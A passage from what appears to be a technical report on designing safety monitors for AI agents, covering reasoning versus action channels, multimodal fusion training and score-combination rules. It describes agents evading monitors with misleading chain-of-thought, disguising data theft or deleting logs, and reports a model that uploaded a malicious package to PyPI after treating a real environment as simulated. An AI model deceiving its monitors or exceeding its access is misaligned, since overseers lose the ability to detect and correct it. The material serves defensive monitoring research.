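F1 scores didn't predict how easily altered reasoning would mislead a judge. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o had almost the same F1, but GPT-4o's false approvals rose more than three times as much. A lenient judge can match a stricter one on F1 because its higher recall offsets its lower precision. GPT-4o approved 92% of the successful runs, while Claude Sonnet 4 approved 84%. The original rate of false approvals was a better guide among these four judges, since the two most lenient were also the easiest to mislead. A company choosing a model for its monitor should therefore check the model's rate of false approvals and also test it with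 altered reasoning.

The warning prompt told the judge to base its decision on the actions and screenshots and not to trust the agent's thoughts blindly. It helped every judge in the table, though it barely helped Pixtral. Majority voting over repeated judgments helped less. GPT-4o's false approval rate still rose by about 93% in relative terms with 4 votes and about 84% with 32.

These remedies also made the judges reject more runs that had succeeded. Giving strong warnings or removing the reasoning cut recall by 10 to 20 points. For o4-mini, removing even the original reasoning lowered recall by about 13 points, probably because the actions are hard to interpret without it. The researchers suspect that the remedies mainly made the judges stricter and did little to help them tell real progress from false claims. In a safety monitor, the same change would lower the miss rate and raise the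 false positive rate. If the company adds a warning to its monitor's prompt, it should adjust the threshold to restore the old false positive rate before deciding whether the warning worked.

The recall figures are less certain than the rest. GPT-5 labeled 500 of the 800 runs, and the researchers checked its labels against one person's on 50 tasks. The labels always matched, but the precision and recall they report for two other models imply that only two or four of those 50 runs succeeded. Labeling errors matter less for the reversed verdicts, because each judge saw the same run before and after. The agents could not alter the websites they used, whereas a coding agent may be able to edit its own logs.

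### OpenAI's comparison of reasoning and actions

OpenAI published 13 evaluations in December 2025, covering 24 environments and divided into three types. Intervention evaluations change something in the agent's surroundings, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor must determine whether the change affected the agent's behaviour. Process evaluations use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs one of several theorems, and the monitor must identify which solution the agent used. In outcome-property evaluations, the monitor must determine whether the result has some measurable property, such as exploiting a flaw in the grading.

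The monitors read only the chain of thought, only the actions and final answer, or all of the agent's messages.

Monitors did much better with the chain of thought than with actions and answers, partly because of the questions used. An agent that picks answer B because of a hint takes the same action as one that worked B out, so a monitor that sees only actions has little evidence to use in an intervention evaluation. Process evaluations have a similar bias whenever the answer doesn't show how the agent reached it. The outcome-property evaluations are the fairest comparison for the backup agent, because a theft, like an exploited grader, leaves evidence in the actions.

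The choice of measure also affects how monitors compare. OpenAI's charts use G-mean², which is the catch rate multiplied by the share of harmless cases that the monitor passes. The example monitor in the first section scores 0.80 × 0.98, or 0.78, when it flags only high scores, and 0.95 × 0.80, or 0.76, when it flags middle scores as well. These results are nearly equal, although the second setting produces ten times as many false alarms. A lead on G-mean² may therefore shrink or disappear at the 1% false positive rate a company can tolerate.

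Several of OpenAI's other results support letting monitors read the agent's reasoning. Agents that reasoned at greater length were easier to monitor. Giving the monitor more time to think also helped more when it could read the chain of thought than when it couldn't. In a preliminary experiment with four reasoning models, OpenAI asked the agent follow-up questions about its conduct, such as whether it had used the hint. The models were less forthcoming in their answers than in their reasoning about the questions, and monitors gained more when they could read that reasoning than when they saw only the answers.

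*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) found that access to the chain of thought improved its monitors in cases where the agent revealed a side task there but left no evidence of it in its tool calls. By the definitions used earlier, that information is unique to the reasoning.

### Useful on average, misleading in some runs

The findings are compatible if reasoning helps the monitor in most runs and misleads it in a few. Suppose a monitor that reads only actions catches 70% of bad runs, while one that reads both reasoning and actions catches 90% of the bad runs whose reasoning reveals the problem but only 40% of those whose reasoning makes the actions look acceptable. These invented figures give the following catch rates.

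| Share of bad runs with misleading reasoning | Actions only | Both channels | Both channels, used well |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 70% | 85% | 88% |
| 40% | 70% | 70% | 82% |
| 60% | 70% | 60% | 78% |

In the last column, the monitor relies on the actions when the reasoning is misleading, so it catches 70% of those runs instead of 40%. In the first row, the monitor clearly does better with the reasoning, and its mistake lowers the overall catch rate by only 3 points, which an evaluation could easily overlook. If the share of misleading reasoning later rises to 60%, the same mistake lowers the catch rate by 18 points, and the monitor would do better without the reasoning.

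In OpenAI's main comparison, the agents wrote their own reasoning, which usually helped the monitor. In *Gaming the Judge*, every altered run had reasoning meant to mislead it. Neither test measures how often a company's own bad runs contain misleading reasoning, and the choice between the rows depends on that frequency.

The effect of replacing actions with reasoning also depends on the monitor. Across the eight monitors in *Monitoring Untrusted Cyber-Offense Agents* (2026), it changed the AUROC by amounts from −0.19 to +0.18. A developer who tests one monitor and then deploys another may get the opposite result.

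The company should therefore report the catch rate separately for runs with misleading reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) similarly recommends that each AI developer publish results for monitors that read actions, reasoning or everything. The results should be broken down by scenario and include at least one scenario in which the agent's reasoning is biased.

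### Evidence from 2026 models

Most of the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier. Nobody appears to have repeated the information-access study or *Gaming the Judge* on the leading models of late 2026, which may well be better at checking an agent's claims against its actions. The evidence from 2026 comes mainly from developers' own reports.

Anthropic investigated a cybersecurity exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its chain of thought, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation.

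Anthropic then ran newer monitors, which read the chain of thought, on its record of this incident and others like it. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and the harm wasn't real, but they caught the other incidents.

The tool outputs contained the evidence that the system was real, not simulated. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the individual outputs without the preceding context, the copies were much more likely to conclude that it was real. So the outputs alone supported a better judgment than the outputs with the reasoning. This resembles the result of *Gaming the Judge*, except that no researcher had altered the reasoning. A single incident can't show how often this happens.

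Monitors that don't see the agent's reasoning can also miss incidents. Anthropic's auto mode, which doesn't read the agent's prose, would have blocked only two of the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. Anthropic's new live blocking monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

The reasoning may also be getting less informative. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. The model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, also reports a significant fall in monitorability for most output lengths with full-context monitors, which read the actions as well as the reasoning. The actions therefore didn't make up for the information missing from the reasoning. Either they lacked that evidence or the monitors failed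 to use it.

Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI has included its comparison of monitors in system cards since GPT-5.4 Thinking, and that Google DeepMind publishes results for monitors of actions, reasoning and both. Anthropic compares monitors with and without the reasoning on a sabotage test. But the developers use different tasks, conditions and measures, so if seeing the reasoning helps one developer's monitors more than another's, that doesn't show that the first developer's models are easier to monitor.

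### Monitors trained on all the channels

No published study appears to have trained a single safety monitor on activations, reasoning, actions and logs together and tested how much the monitor uses each.

Existing trained monitors usually leave out some of these channels on purpose. The monitors in *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents* don't read activations. They also don't read the agent's private reasoning, because a future model might reason without writing anything down. Oldfield and colleagues trained monitors that read activations and have no separate input for actions or logs.

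The closest test, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026), compared monitors that read visible text, activations or both in four settings. The first two settings were recognising high-stakes requests and predicting whether a model would refuse a request. The other two used agents. In AgentDojo, an agent read a tool result containing an attacker's instruction, and the monitor predicted whether the agent would carry it out. In ST-WebAgentBench, the monitor predicted whether a web agent would fail its task.

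Gao set each threshold on separate data, aiming to keep the false positive rate below 5%. "None" means there were too few harmless examples to set a threshold.

| Setting | AUROC: text | AUROC: activations | AUROC: both | Catch rate: text | Catch rate: activations | Catch rate: both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High-stakes requests | 0.940 | 0.945 | 0.957 | 38% | 50% | 64% |
| Refusals | 0.899 | 0.934 | 0.935 | 61% | 72% | 72% |
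| AgentDojo | 0.786 | 0.803 | 0.799 | 5% | 5% | 3% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 0.850 | 0.874 | 0.871 | none | none | none |

Using both channels together clearly beat the better single channel only on the high-stakes requests. There, AUROC rose by only 0.017 over the text monitor, but the catch rate rose by 26 points. For refusals, adding text to the activations changed almost nothing. In AgentDojo, the percentages represent two, two and one of 38 cases, too few to rank the monitors, but none of the three was much use at that threshold.

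The thresholds in the last row are missing because of a limit that applies to any monitor. Suppose the company sets its threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless tasks. The chance that the true false positive rate is above 5% can be as high as 0.95^m, which drops below 5% only when m reaches 59, and ST-WebAgentBench had 23 harmless tasks. For a 1% false positive rate, the company would need 299, and repeated runs of the same task don't count as independent.

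Gao combined the scores of separately trained monitors, so the experiment can't show whether joint training makes a monitor ignore some of its evidence. The text side also had no separate input for private reasoning or system logs.

The case that joint training makes safety monitors neglect channels therefore rests on the theory of gradient descent and on experiments with images, video and hospital records. These give good reason to expect neglect, but they don't show how often it happens or how many bad runs a monitor misses because of it. A company that trains a monitor on all four channels will have to measure both on its own monitor.

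## Training a monitor to use every channel

If the audit shows that the company's joint monitor makes too little use of the system log, the developer can change the training data, the training procedure or the way the monitor combines its channels. Changing the data is the easiest to try and can be done for any trained monitor.

### A common scale

The first step is to z-score the inputs, which means subtracting each input's training average and dividing by its standard deviation. In the earlier example of two equally accurate channels on different scales, the network took six times as long to learn the smaller one. With z-scored inputs, it would learn both at the same time.

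A channel that supplies many values needs a further correction. If the activations supply 4,000 values and the log supplies 40, the activations still have 100 times the log's total variance after z-scoring. Dividing each z-scored value by the square root of the number of values in its channel gives both channels a total variance of 1.

Rescaling takes almost no effort. In *Fusion or Confusion?*, Rheude, Eils and Wild (2025) z-scored the inputs for every method in a large comparison. But rescaling can't help when one channel is easier to learn regardless of scale. In the earlier case where the network learned the less accurate channel first, z-scoring would make it learn the more accurate one first, but the other would still take almost five times as long. If the reasoning identifies every bad run in the training set, a late-fusion network may never learn to use the log, whatever the log's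 scale.

### Cases in which the easy channel fails

The company can add training runs in which it has deleted the reasoning, replaced it with routine remarks about the repair, or rewritten it to falsely describe the upload as an approved backup. The tool calls, the log and the label stay the same.

Bad runs whose reasoning has been edited to be neutral keep the loss from falling too early. Suppose 20 of the 100 bad runs are edited this way. Once the monitor reaches a margin of 6 on the other 80, those runs contribute 0.0025 each to the gradient, or 0.2 in total. The 20 edited runs are still near a margin of zero and contribute about 0.5 each, or 10 in total. They supply 98% of the gradient from bad runs, and the monitor can reduce their loss only by using another channel or memorising them.

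Kaffeza, Georgiou and Potamianos (2026), in *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, show what can happen without such cases. They trained a network on two synthetic channels. One was easy to learn and predicted the label perfectly in training but not in testing, while the other was informative in both. The network scored 100% in training and 10.1% in testing. They then tried OGM-GE, which weakens the gradient of the leading channel and adds noise. It strongly suppressed the easy channel, but the test score was still 10.1%.

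The developer should edit harmless runs in the same way and at the same rate as bad ones, or the monitor may learn to treat bland reasoning as a sign of theft. Some harmless runs should also contain suspicious reasoning, such as a plan to copy the database that the agent never carries out. After each edit, the developer has to run the new transcript through the agent's model again, because the old activations may still encode the original plan. If the label depends on what the agent intended, rewriting the reasoning may make the label wrong.

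### Dropping channels at random

Channel dropout produces cases with missing channels automatically. For a monitor with four channels, the training program could do the following each time it uses a run:

1. With probability 0.5, keep all four channels.
2. Otherwise, pick one of the 14 smaller non-empty sets of channels at random and keep only those.
3. Replace every other channel with a fixed "missing" marker.
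4. Compute the loss with the run's original label and update the weights.

Each channel is then missing a quarter of the time, and the log is the only channel about once in 28 times.

Kenneth, Khosmood and Edalat (2026) used a similar schedule with text, audio and video in *Mitigating Strong-Modality Collapse in Multimodal Learning via Inverted Asymmetric Fusion*. They kept all three channels for the first 15 passes through the data, then kept all three with probability 0.4, and each pair and each single channel with probability 0.1. Removing both channel dropout and mixup, which blends pairs of training examples, lowered accuracy by up to 4.1 points. Channel dropout accounted for more of the benefit than mixup.

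Ordinary dropout, which switches off random neurons, is a poor substitute. In *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019) found that with dropout, a network using sound and video scored only 0.3 points higher than one using video alone. Early stopping and pre-training didn't help either.

Channel dropout teaches the monitor to use the log when the reasoning is absent, but the company still needs training runs in which the two conflict, to teach the monitor to rely on the log even when the reasoning contains an innocent explanation. Dropout also makes a missing log look routine, which would benefit an agent that deletes its log, so a separate rule should flag missing logs.

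Dropping a channel can also remove the only evidence of a theft, leaving an input that looks harmless but is still labelled "bad". A few such examples rightly make the monitor less certain when a channel is missing, but too many may cause it to start memorising runs.

### A separate loss for each channel

The developer can also give each channel its own output and its own loss, so that the log's encoder keeps learning after the joint loss has become small. Researchers had already combined losses this way when training one network for several tasks, using weights that were equal, tuned by hand or learned during training. Gradient blending, which Wang and colleagues proposed, minimises a weighted sum of the separate losses and the joint loss, giving more weight to those that generalise well and overfit little. Each weight is proportional to G/O², where G is the fall in validation loss over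 a trial period and O is the growth in the gap between validation and training loss.

Suppose the reasoning lowers the validation loss by 0.4 while its gap grows by 0.2, and the log lowers it by 0.2 while its gap grows by 0.1. The ratios are 10 and 20, so the log gets twice the weight, even though it lowered the loss by half as much. On Kinetics, a video dataset covering 400 human actions, Wang and colleagues raised accuracy from 71.7% to 75.8%, compared with 72.6% for video alone. The method requires a trial period of training for each channel. The weights would be unreliable with few bad runs, because estimating O at half its true value quadruples the weight.

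Wei, Luo and Luo (2025), in *Boosting Multimodal Learning via Disentangled Gradient Learning*, go further and stop the joint loss from updating the encoders. They argue that joint training slows learning even in the leading channel, because once the combined prediction is confident, every encoder receives a smaller gradient. Their method calculates each channel's loss with the other channels' encodings set to zero and uses that loss to update only that channel's encoder. The joint loss updates only the fusion module and the final classifier.

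The main test was CREMA-D, a set of 7,442 clips in which actors express six emotions. A network trained on video alone reached 68.2% accuracy, but the video branch of a plain joint network reached only 36.7%. With disentangled gradient learning, the video branch reached 69.1%. The table gives the accuracy of the combined prediction on four datasets of video with sound. The last also includes text.

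| Dataset | Plain joint network | Gradient blending | Disentangled gradient learning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CREMA-D (emotions) | 65.1% | 69.2% | 77.5% |
| Kinetics-Sounds (actions) | 64.5% | 69.6% | 74.8% |
| VGGSound (sound events) | 47.9% | 49.3% | 52.5% |
| MOSI (sentiment) | 76.8% | 78.0% | 79.8% |

The drawback for a monitor is that it can miss synergistic evidence, which is informative only when channels are combined, such as an address in the log that differs from the one in the reasoning. The log's own loss doesn't train the log encoder to preserve that address, and the joint loss no longer trains that encoder at all. A developer who expects such cases should let the joint loss keep training the encoders and add the separate losses to it.

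### Slowing the leading channel

Another group of methods holds back the channel that learns fastest. Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout (2025), in *MILES*, do this with the learning rate. After each pass through the data, they measure the joint network's validation accuracy M_AB and the accuracies M_A and M_B of the two channels' own outputs. They then calculate a version of the conditional utilisation rate for each channel:

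u_A = (M_AB − M_B) / M_AB

u_B = (M_AB − M_A) / M_AB

If the two rates differ by more than a threshold such as 0.2, the training procedure multiplies the leading channel's learning rate by a factor such as 0.5 for the next pass.

Compared with a plain joint network, MILES raised accuracy from 62.6% to 75.1% on CREMA-D, from 98.4% to 99.8% on written and spoken digits (S-MNIST), and from 98.2% to 99.7% on pictures with spoken labels (LUMA). For film genres (MM-IMDb), the F1 score rose from 63.3 to 65.1, just 0.7 points above a model that used only the plot summaries. Part of the benefit comes from MILES's use of separate losses, which gave 98.7% on LUMA without any slowing.

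The difference between the two rates simplifies to (M_A − M_B)/M_AB, the gap between the accuracies of the two channels alone, divided by the joint monitor's accuracy. If the joint monitor is 80% accurate, the reasoning alone 76% and the log alone 40%, the difference is 0.45, and MILES lowers the reasoning channel's learning rate. It would do this even if no monitor could exceed 40% accuracy using only the log. On LUMA, cutting the leading channel's learning rate to a hundredth of its original value lowered accuracy to 86.7%.

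Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Redundancy Regulation for Balanced Multimodal Information Refinement*, try to avoid slowing a channel that is still learning something useful. They intervene only when the leading channel's predictions have nearly stopped improving, its encoding reacts strongly to small random changes in the input, and the two channels' encodings of the same examples are similar. A large difference between the encodings may mean that the leading channel has evidence the other lacks. The correction is at right angles to the gradient, so to a first approximation it doesn't slow the fall in the loss.

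This method raised accuracy from 66.5% to 73.9% on CREMA-D and from 64.3% to 71.1% on Kinetics-Sounds. Combined with separate losses, it reached 77.7% and 74.0%, compared with 70.7% and 68.1% for separate losses alone. The similarity condition may not suit a monitor well, because a log that records what the reasoning leaves out could have a very different encoding from the reasoning. The method would then not reduce the reasoning's lead over the log.

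### Training the channels separately first

The company can build a joint monitor starting from the encoders of the single-channel monitors it already has from measuring baselines. Tang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion*, found that the amount of separate training matters a great deal. On CREMA-D, with the audio encoder trained alone for 5 passes, increasing the video encoder's separate training from 1 pass to 100 raised the final accuracy from 60.1% to 81.3%.

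To decide when to begin joint training, the method estimates the unique, shared and synergistic information in the encodings every 5 passes. If one channel has far more unique information than the other, the method pauses training for the channel with more. Joint training begins once the synergistic information has fallen a set amount below its peak.

| Dataset | Better single channel | Plain joint network | Two-stage method |
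|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CREMA-D | 56.7% | 59.5% | 83.5% |
| AVE (sound and video events) | 59.4% | 62.7% | 73.6% |
| Coloured and grey digits | 99.3% | 53.3% | 95.8% |
| UCF-101 (actions, from images and motion) | 78.6% | 81.8% | 93.8% |

Accuracy depended more on when the channels were joined than on keeping them balanced. Turning off the pauses gave the same accuracy as their best setting, while accuracy was very sensitive to the synergy threshold. On the digits, even the two-stage network did worse than a network given only the grey images.

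The method trains the encoders for up to 150 passes before 100 passes of joint training, so the plain network should get a similar amount of training in a fair comparison. If there are few bad runs, estimates of synergy may also be too noisy to use in choosing when to start joint training. The developer could instead save each encoder at five stages, try the combinations and keep the one that does best on validation runs. This gives 25 combinations for two channels and 625 for four, so with four the developer would have to try only a sample.

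### Changing how the channels are joined

If the monitor still neglects a channel, the developer can redesign the fusion module. Kenneth and colleagues studied fusion by attention, in which each channel's encoding takes in information from the others. On MultiHuSE, a set of 2,407 clips labelled with five styles of humour, a text-only classifier was 74.9% accurate. The same classifier was 56.4% accurate on the text encoding once that encoding had been fused with audio and video.

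Their alternative, inverted asymmetric fusion, passes the strongest channel through unchanged. The weaker channels still take in information from it, and a gate weights each channel's prediction separately for each example. Before fusion, the weaker encoders usually learn to imitate the strongest one. The symmetric baseline in the table uses the same improved encoders.

| Dataset | Best single channel | Symmetric fusion | Inverted asymmetric fusion |
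|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MultiHuSE (humour style) | 74.9% | 74.3% | 78.1% |
| UR-FUNNY (humour) | 62.5% | 68.9% | 70.7% |
| MUStARD (sarcasm) | 78.1% | 82.5% | 83.3% |

The gain over symmetric fusion was statistically significant for MultiHuSE in this configuration but not for MUStARD. For UR-FUNNY, the average over five random starts was 69.7%, a gain of 0.8 points. The fall to 56.4% may also overstate how much information the text encoding lost, since the encoding could have kept information in a form that the old classifier couldn't use.

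This design could make a monitor's dependence on the reasoning permanent, if the reasoning is the strongest channel in training. Kenneth and colleagues choose the protected channel by its accuracy, but the company could protect the log instead because the agent can't write to it. Nobody appears to have tested this. The gate could still give the log little weight, so the developer would have to check it. (The changes to the encoders by Chaudhuri and colleagues, described earlier, are an alternative when noise is the problem.)

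### When a channel should count for less

A monitor should not weight its channels equally when one is noisier than another. Suppose its score is a weighted average of a reasoning score and a log score, with weights w1 and w2 that add up to 1. If the two scores' errors are independent and have variances V1 and V2, the variance of the average is w1²V1 + w2²V2, which is smallest when w1/w2 = V2/V1. Each weight should therefore be inversely proportional to its channel's variance.

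If the reasoning score has a variance of 1 and the log score has a variance of 4, the best weights are 0.8 and 0.2, which give a variance of 0.8. Equal weights give a variance of 1.25, which is worse than using the reasoning score alone, so the log score improves the monitor only if its weight is small.

Wei, Luo and Luo (2025), in *Improving Multimodal Learning via Imbalanced Learning*, use this result to argue against balancing. On CREMA-D, accuracy rose when they multiplied the gradient of the audio branch by five, even though audio was already the more accurate branch of the joint network. On AVE, where audio is much the better channel, three balancing methods lowered accuracy from 66.2% to between 63.6% and 65.6%. Their own method, which adjusts the gradients towards the inverse-variance ratio and adds separate losses, reached 72.9%. *Contribution-Guided Asymmetric Learning for Robust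 Multimodal Fusion under Imbalance and Noise* (2025) also criticizes balancing methods for treating all channels as equally important.

The method estimates a channel's variance from how uncertain its predictions are. This is risky for a monitor because reasoning that confidently describes a theft as a routine backup would get a large weight. The company should instead estimate each channel's errors on held-out runs, including runs in which the agent tries to mislead the monitor.

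### The case against balancing methods

Kaffeza and colleagues tested whether balancing methods help with sentiment analysis, using two sets of video clips, CMU-MOSI and CMU-MOSEI. The networks sorted clips into three sentiment classes for MOSI and seven for MOSEI. Each channel had its own small encoder, and a shared classifier took the encodings side by side as input. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each method and averaged the results over five random starts.

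OGM and AGM adjust the channels' gradients, PMR reweights the loss, and ReconBoost trains the channels in turn. The table shows each method's change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the plain joint network.

| Method | Audio and video, MOSI | Audio and video, MOSEI | Text and video, MOSI | Text and video, MOSEI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain joint network (accuracy) | 54.9% | 32.6% | 74.4% | 44.0% |
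| OGM | −1.6 | +0.1 | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| AGM | −1.2 | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| PMR | −3.4 | −0.1 | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| ReconBoost | −7.6 | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| Encoders trained separately first | −3.5 | 0.0 | +1.4 | +1.2 |

No balancing method helped in every column of the results, and most of the gains were small enough to be due to chance. First training the encoders separately worked best whenever text was present. ReconBoost's 0.8-point gain disappeared with a different optimiser. Measuring the channels' progress on separate data made some methods more stable but not consistently better.

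Kaffeza and colleagues argue that the methods wrongly treat how fast a channel fits the training data as a measure of how much it contributes to correct predictions. A low training loss can come from real evidence, memorised examples or a misleading shortcut. In their synthetic test, OGM-GE suppressed an easy channel that was reliable in training but not in testing. When they made the channel reliable in testing too, OGM-GE still suppressed it, and accuracy fell from 99.2% to 97.4%.

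A channel's own loss also can't show what the channel contributes when combined with another. In another test, a hidden switch determined which of two channels held the answer, and the network could find the switch's position only by comparing the channels. Each channel alone did about as well as guessing. The plain joint network reached 88%, but OGM lowered this to 76%, because the two losses looked the same and the method weakened both gradients.

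The best weights can also differ between clips. On MOSI, with sentiment reduced to two classes, the best fixed weights gave 79.9% accuracy, and choosing the best weights for each clip gave 88.6%. The second figure is optimistic because the researchers used the correct answers to choose the weights. They recommend setting weights by held-out accuracy, but in their test this did about as well as setting them by training loss.

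The study didn't test any of the 2025 and 2026 methods described above, and its audio and video may have contained little extra information about sentiment for any method to use.

In *Fusion or Confusion?*, Rheude and colleagues reimplemented 19 methods for combining channels, including disentangled gradient learning, and tested them on nine datasets with up to 23 channels. They compared these methods with a carefully tuned baseline that had one encoder per channel and a transformer to combine the encodings. No method had more than about a 30% probability of beating the baseline by over 1%. The probability that the baseline was better than disentangled gradient learning exceeded 95%.

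That is hard to reconcile with a 12-point gain on CREMA-D, one of the nine datasets. One possible reason is that Rheude and colleagues never put the same person in both training and test data, while disentangled gradient learning was evaluated on a random split of the clips. Another is that the baselines differed. The table compares CREMA-D results from five papers.

| Method | Plain joint network | Gradient blending | New method |
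|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Disentangled gradient learning | 65.1% | 69.2% | 77.5% |
| MILES | 62.6% | 71.8% | 75.1% |
| Redundancy regulation, with separate losses | 66.5% | 69.6% | 77.7% |
| Two-stage training | 59.5% | 63.8% | 83.5% |
| Inverse-variance weighting | 58.8% | 68.8% | 76.6% |

The plain network's accuracy varies by almost 8 points between papers, so a method's advantage depends heavily on how well its developers trained the baseline.

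Both critiques mainly measure average accuracy on test data that resemble the training data, which can hide an improvement on rare cases. The company should therefore judge a remedy on the bad runs whose reasoning looks innocent.

### From video clips to agent transcripts

Nearly all the evidence for these remedies comes from models that classify audio, video and text, and it can carry over only to a monitor with a similar structure. Methods that adjust, cut off or pre-train a channel's encoder need a separate encoder for each channel. A language model fine-tuned on whole transcripts has no separate encoders, but the developer can still edit its training cases, drop channels from its input, or add a loss for inputs that contain only the log.

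The company would also need enough bad runs to steer the training. Suppose it keeps 20 for validation, and the true catch rates are 80% for the reasoning output and 60% for the log output. The measured difference would have a standard error of about 14 points if the errors were independent. With a joint catch rate of 85%, MILES slows learning from the reasoning when the measured difference is above 17 points. Although the true difference is 20 points, this would happen after only about 58% of validation checks, which is close to chance. Channel dropout with fixed settings avoids this problem.

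Synthetic bad runs would have to resemble real ones in every channel. If one script generated all the thefts, they might share an upload address as well as a phrase in the reasoning. A remedy that shifts the monitor's attention to the log would then teach it to recognise that address. The company should test the monitor on bad runs from a different source, with addresses and wording that never appear in training.

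A sensible first attempt is to rescale the channels, add edited runs, use channel dropout and start from separately trained encoders. The developer should compare each further method with the resulting monitor, using the same data, the same amount of tuning and several random starts. The developer can then use the audit described earlier to check whether any gain comes from the log.

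## Combining the scores of separate monitors

The company can train a separate monitor for each channel and combine their scores, instead of training a joint monitor. Training one monitor then can't interfere with training another, but none of them can detect when two channels conflict.

### Combination rules at an equal false positive rate

The simplest rules use each monitor's own threshold. The company can flag a run if either monitor's score is above its threshold, or only if both are.

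Suppose two monitors each flag 1% of harmless runs, and their false alarms are independent. A rule that flags a run when either monitor does will flag 1.99% of harmless runs (1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or 1,990 in every 100,000. With four such monitors, a rule that flags a run when any of them does will flag 3,940. A rule that requires both of two monitors to flag a run will flag only 10. If the two monitors always raised false alarms on the same runs, each two-monitor rule would flag 1,000.

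To compare the rules fairly, the company has to hold the total false positive rate constant. If that rate is 1%, each monitor can flag about 0.5% of harmless runs when a flag from either monitor is enough, and 10% when both monitors must flag the same run.

A third option is to average the scores and set one threshold on the average. The scores need a common scale first, or a language model's rating from 0 to 10 will outweigh a probe's probability from 0 to 1. The usual solution is calibration, which converts each score to a probability, so that about 30% of the runs with a score of 0.3 are bad. Calibration depends on the share of bad runs in the data, which is usually far higher in a test set than in real use. The company could instead convert each monitor's scores to z-scores, using the average and standard deviation of its scores on harmless runs.

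The table compares the rules in an invented case, at a total false positive rate of 1%. Each monitor's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, evidence of theft raises a score by 3, and the two scores are otherwise independent. In the first column, every theft leaves evidence in both the reasoning and the log. In the second, half the thefts leave evidence only in the reasoning and the other half only in the log.

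| Rule | Catch rate, evidence in both channels | Catch rate, evidence in one channel |
|---|---:|---:|
| One monitor alone | 75% | 38% |
| Flag if either monitor does | 89% | 67% |
| Flag only if both monitors do | 92% | 10% |
| Average the scores | 97% | 42% |

Averaging works best when both channels contain evidence, because the noise in the two scores partly cancels. When only one channel contains evidence, the either-monitor rule works better, because averaging mixes that evidence with noise from the other channel. The both-monitors rule misses nine thefts in ten in this case, and an agent could evade it by fooling just one monitor.

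The either-monitor rule would look better than it is if the total false alarm rate were not fixed. With each monitor allowed a 1% false alarm rate, the rule would catch 94% of thefts in the first column, but 5 percentage points of that would come from doubling the false alarms. A company that expects both kinds of theft could raise an alarm when the average score is high or when either monitor's own score passes a very high threshold, and divide the 1% false alarm rate among these alarms.

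### How a learned combiner can bring neglect back

The company can also learn the weights with a small combiner, such as the logistic regression described earlier for stacking. If one monitor's score is much better on the training runs, the combiner will weight it heavily, and the other channel may again have little influence.

Suppose a theft in the training data raises the reasoning score by 4 and the log score by 2. Each score has a standard deviation of 1, and their errors are independent. The best weights for those data are in the ratio 4 to 2. After deployment, the agent stops writing down its plans, so its reasoning score is no higher during a theft than during a harmless run. The next table gives the catch rates at a total false positive rate of 1%.

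| Rule | Reasoning reveals the theft | Reasoning looks harmless |
|---|---:|---:|
| Learned weights | 98% | 8% |
| Equal weights | 97% | 18% |
| Flag if either monitor does | 94% | 29% |
| Log monitor alone | 37% | 37% |

Learning the weights gains one point in ordinary cases but loses ten when the reasoning stops being informative. If the validation runs resembled the training runs, the developer would see only the gain during validation. But the developer can see the neglect of the log in the weights, and can set a minimum weight for the log or include runs with harmless-looking reasoning when fitting the combiner.

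*Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (Liu, Tang and Tung, 2026) uses another safeguard in a detector of wrong answers. It drops each of the combiner's input classifiers with probability 0.3 during the combiner's training, so that the combiner can't depend on any one of them. This resembles the channel dropout described earlier, but happens after the separate classifiers have finished training.

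A learned combiner may not be worth the risk if simple averaging does almost as well. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, tried 21 weightings of two detectors. They chose one using the test data, which favors it, but its AUROC was still only 0.9240, compared with 0.9236 for equal weights.

### When blending helped and when it hurt

Four studies from 2026 show how much the results of combining evidence can vary. All four tested the detection of factual errors, not misbehaviour by agents, so they are more useful for explaining what makes a combination work than for predicting how much it will help.

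Rathmayr and colleagues combined a text detector and a probe to find answers that the retrieved documents don't support. The text detector marks unsupported passages. The probe reads the activations of a separate model as that model processes the documents, the question and the finished answer. On 2,700 answers, the AUROC was 0.864 for the text detector, 0.894 for the probe and 0.924 for a weighted average of their scores.

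The two detectors had different strengths. On answers that described structured data, the text detector did slightly better, at 0.897 against 0.880. On summaries, the probe did much better, at 0.838 against 0.746. The average beat both detectors on the output of each of the six language models that had written the answers. (The overall figures are somewhat flattering, because some of those models made far more errors than others. Averaged over the six models, the blend's AUROC was 0.896, still 0.039 above the probe's.)

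In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) combined two detectors of words invented by Whisper, a speech transcription model. One detector compared the transcript with a correct one, and the other used Whisper's internal states. A logistic regression on the two scores and the length of the recording reached an AUROC of 0.900, compared with 0.878 and 0.850 for the separate detectors.

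At the paper's thresholds, the combined detector caught 65.7% of hallucinations, compared with 74.1% for the text detector and 66.7% for the internal one. But it also raised far fewer false alarms, so comparing only the catch rates would make the combination look worse than it was. The paper's precision figures imply about 27 false alarms for every 100 real hallucinations with the combined detector, compared with 62 for the text detector and 48 for the internal one.

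This combination is also unusable in most deployments because the text detector needs a correct transcript. With text features that don't require one, the best text detector's F1 score fell from 62.8% to 37.7%.

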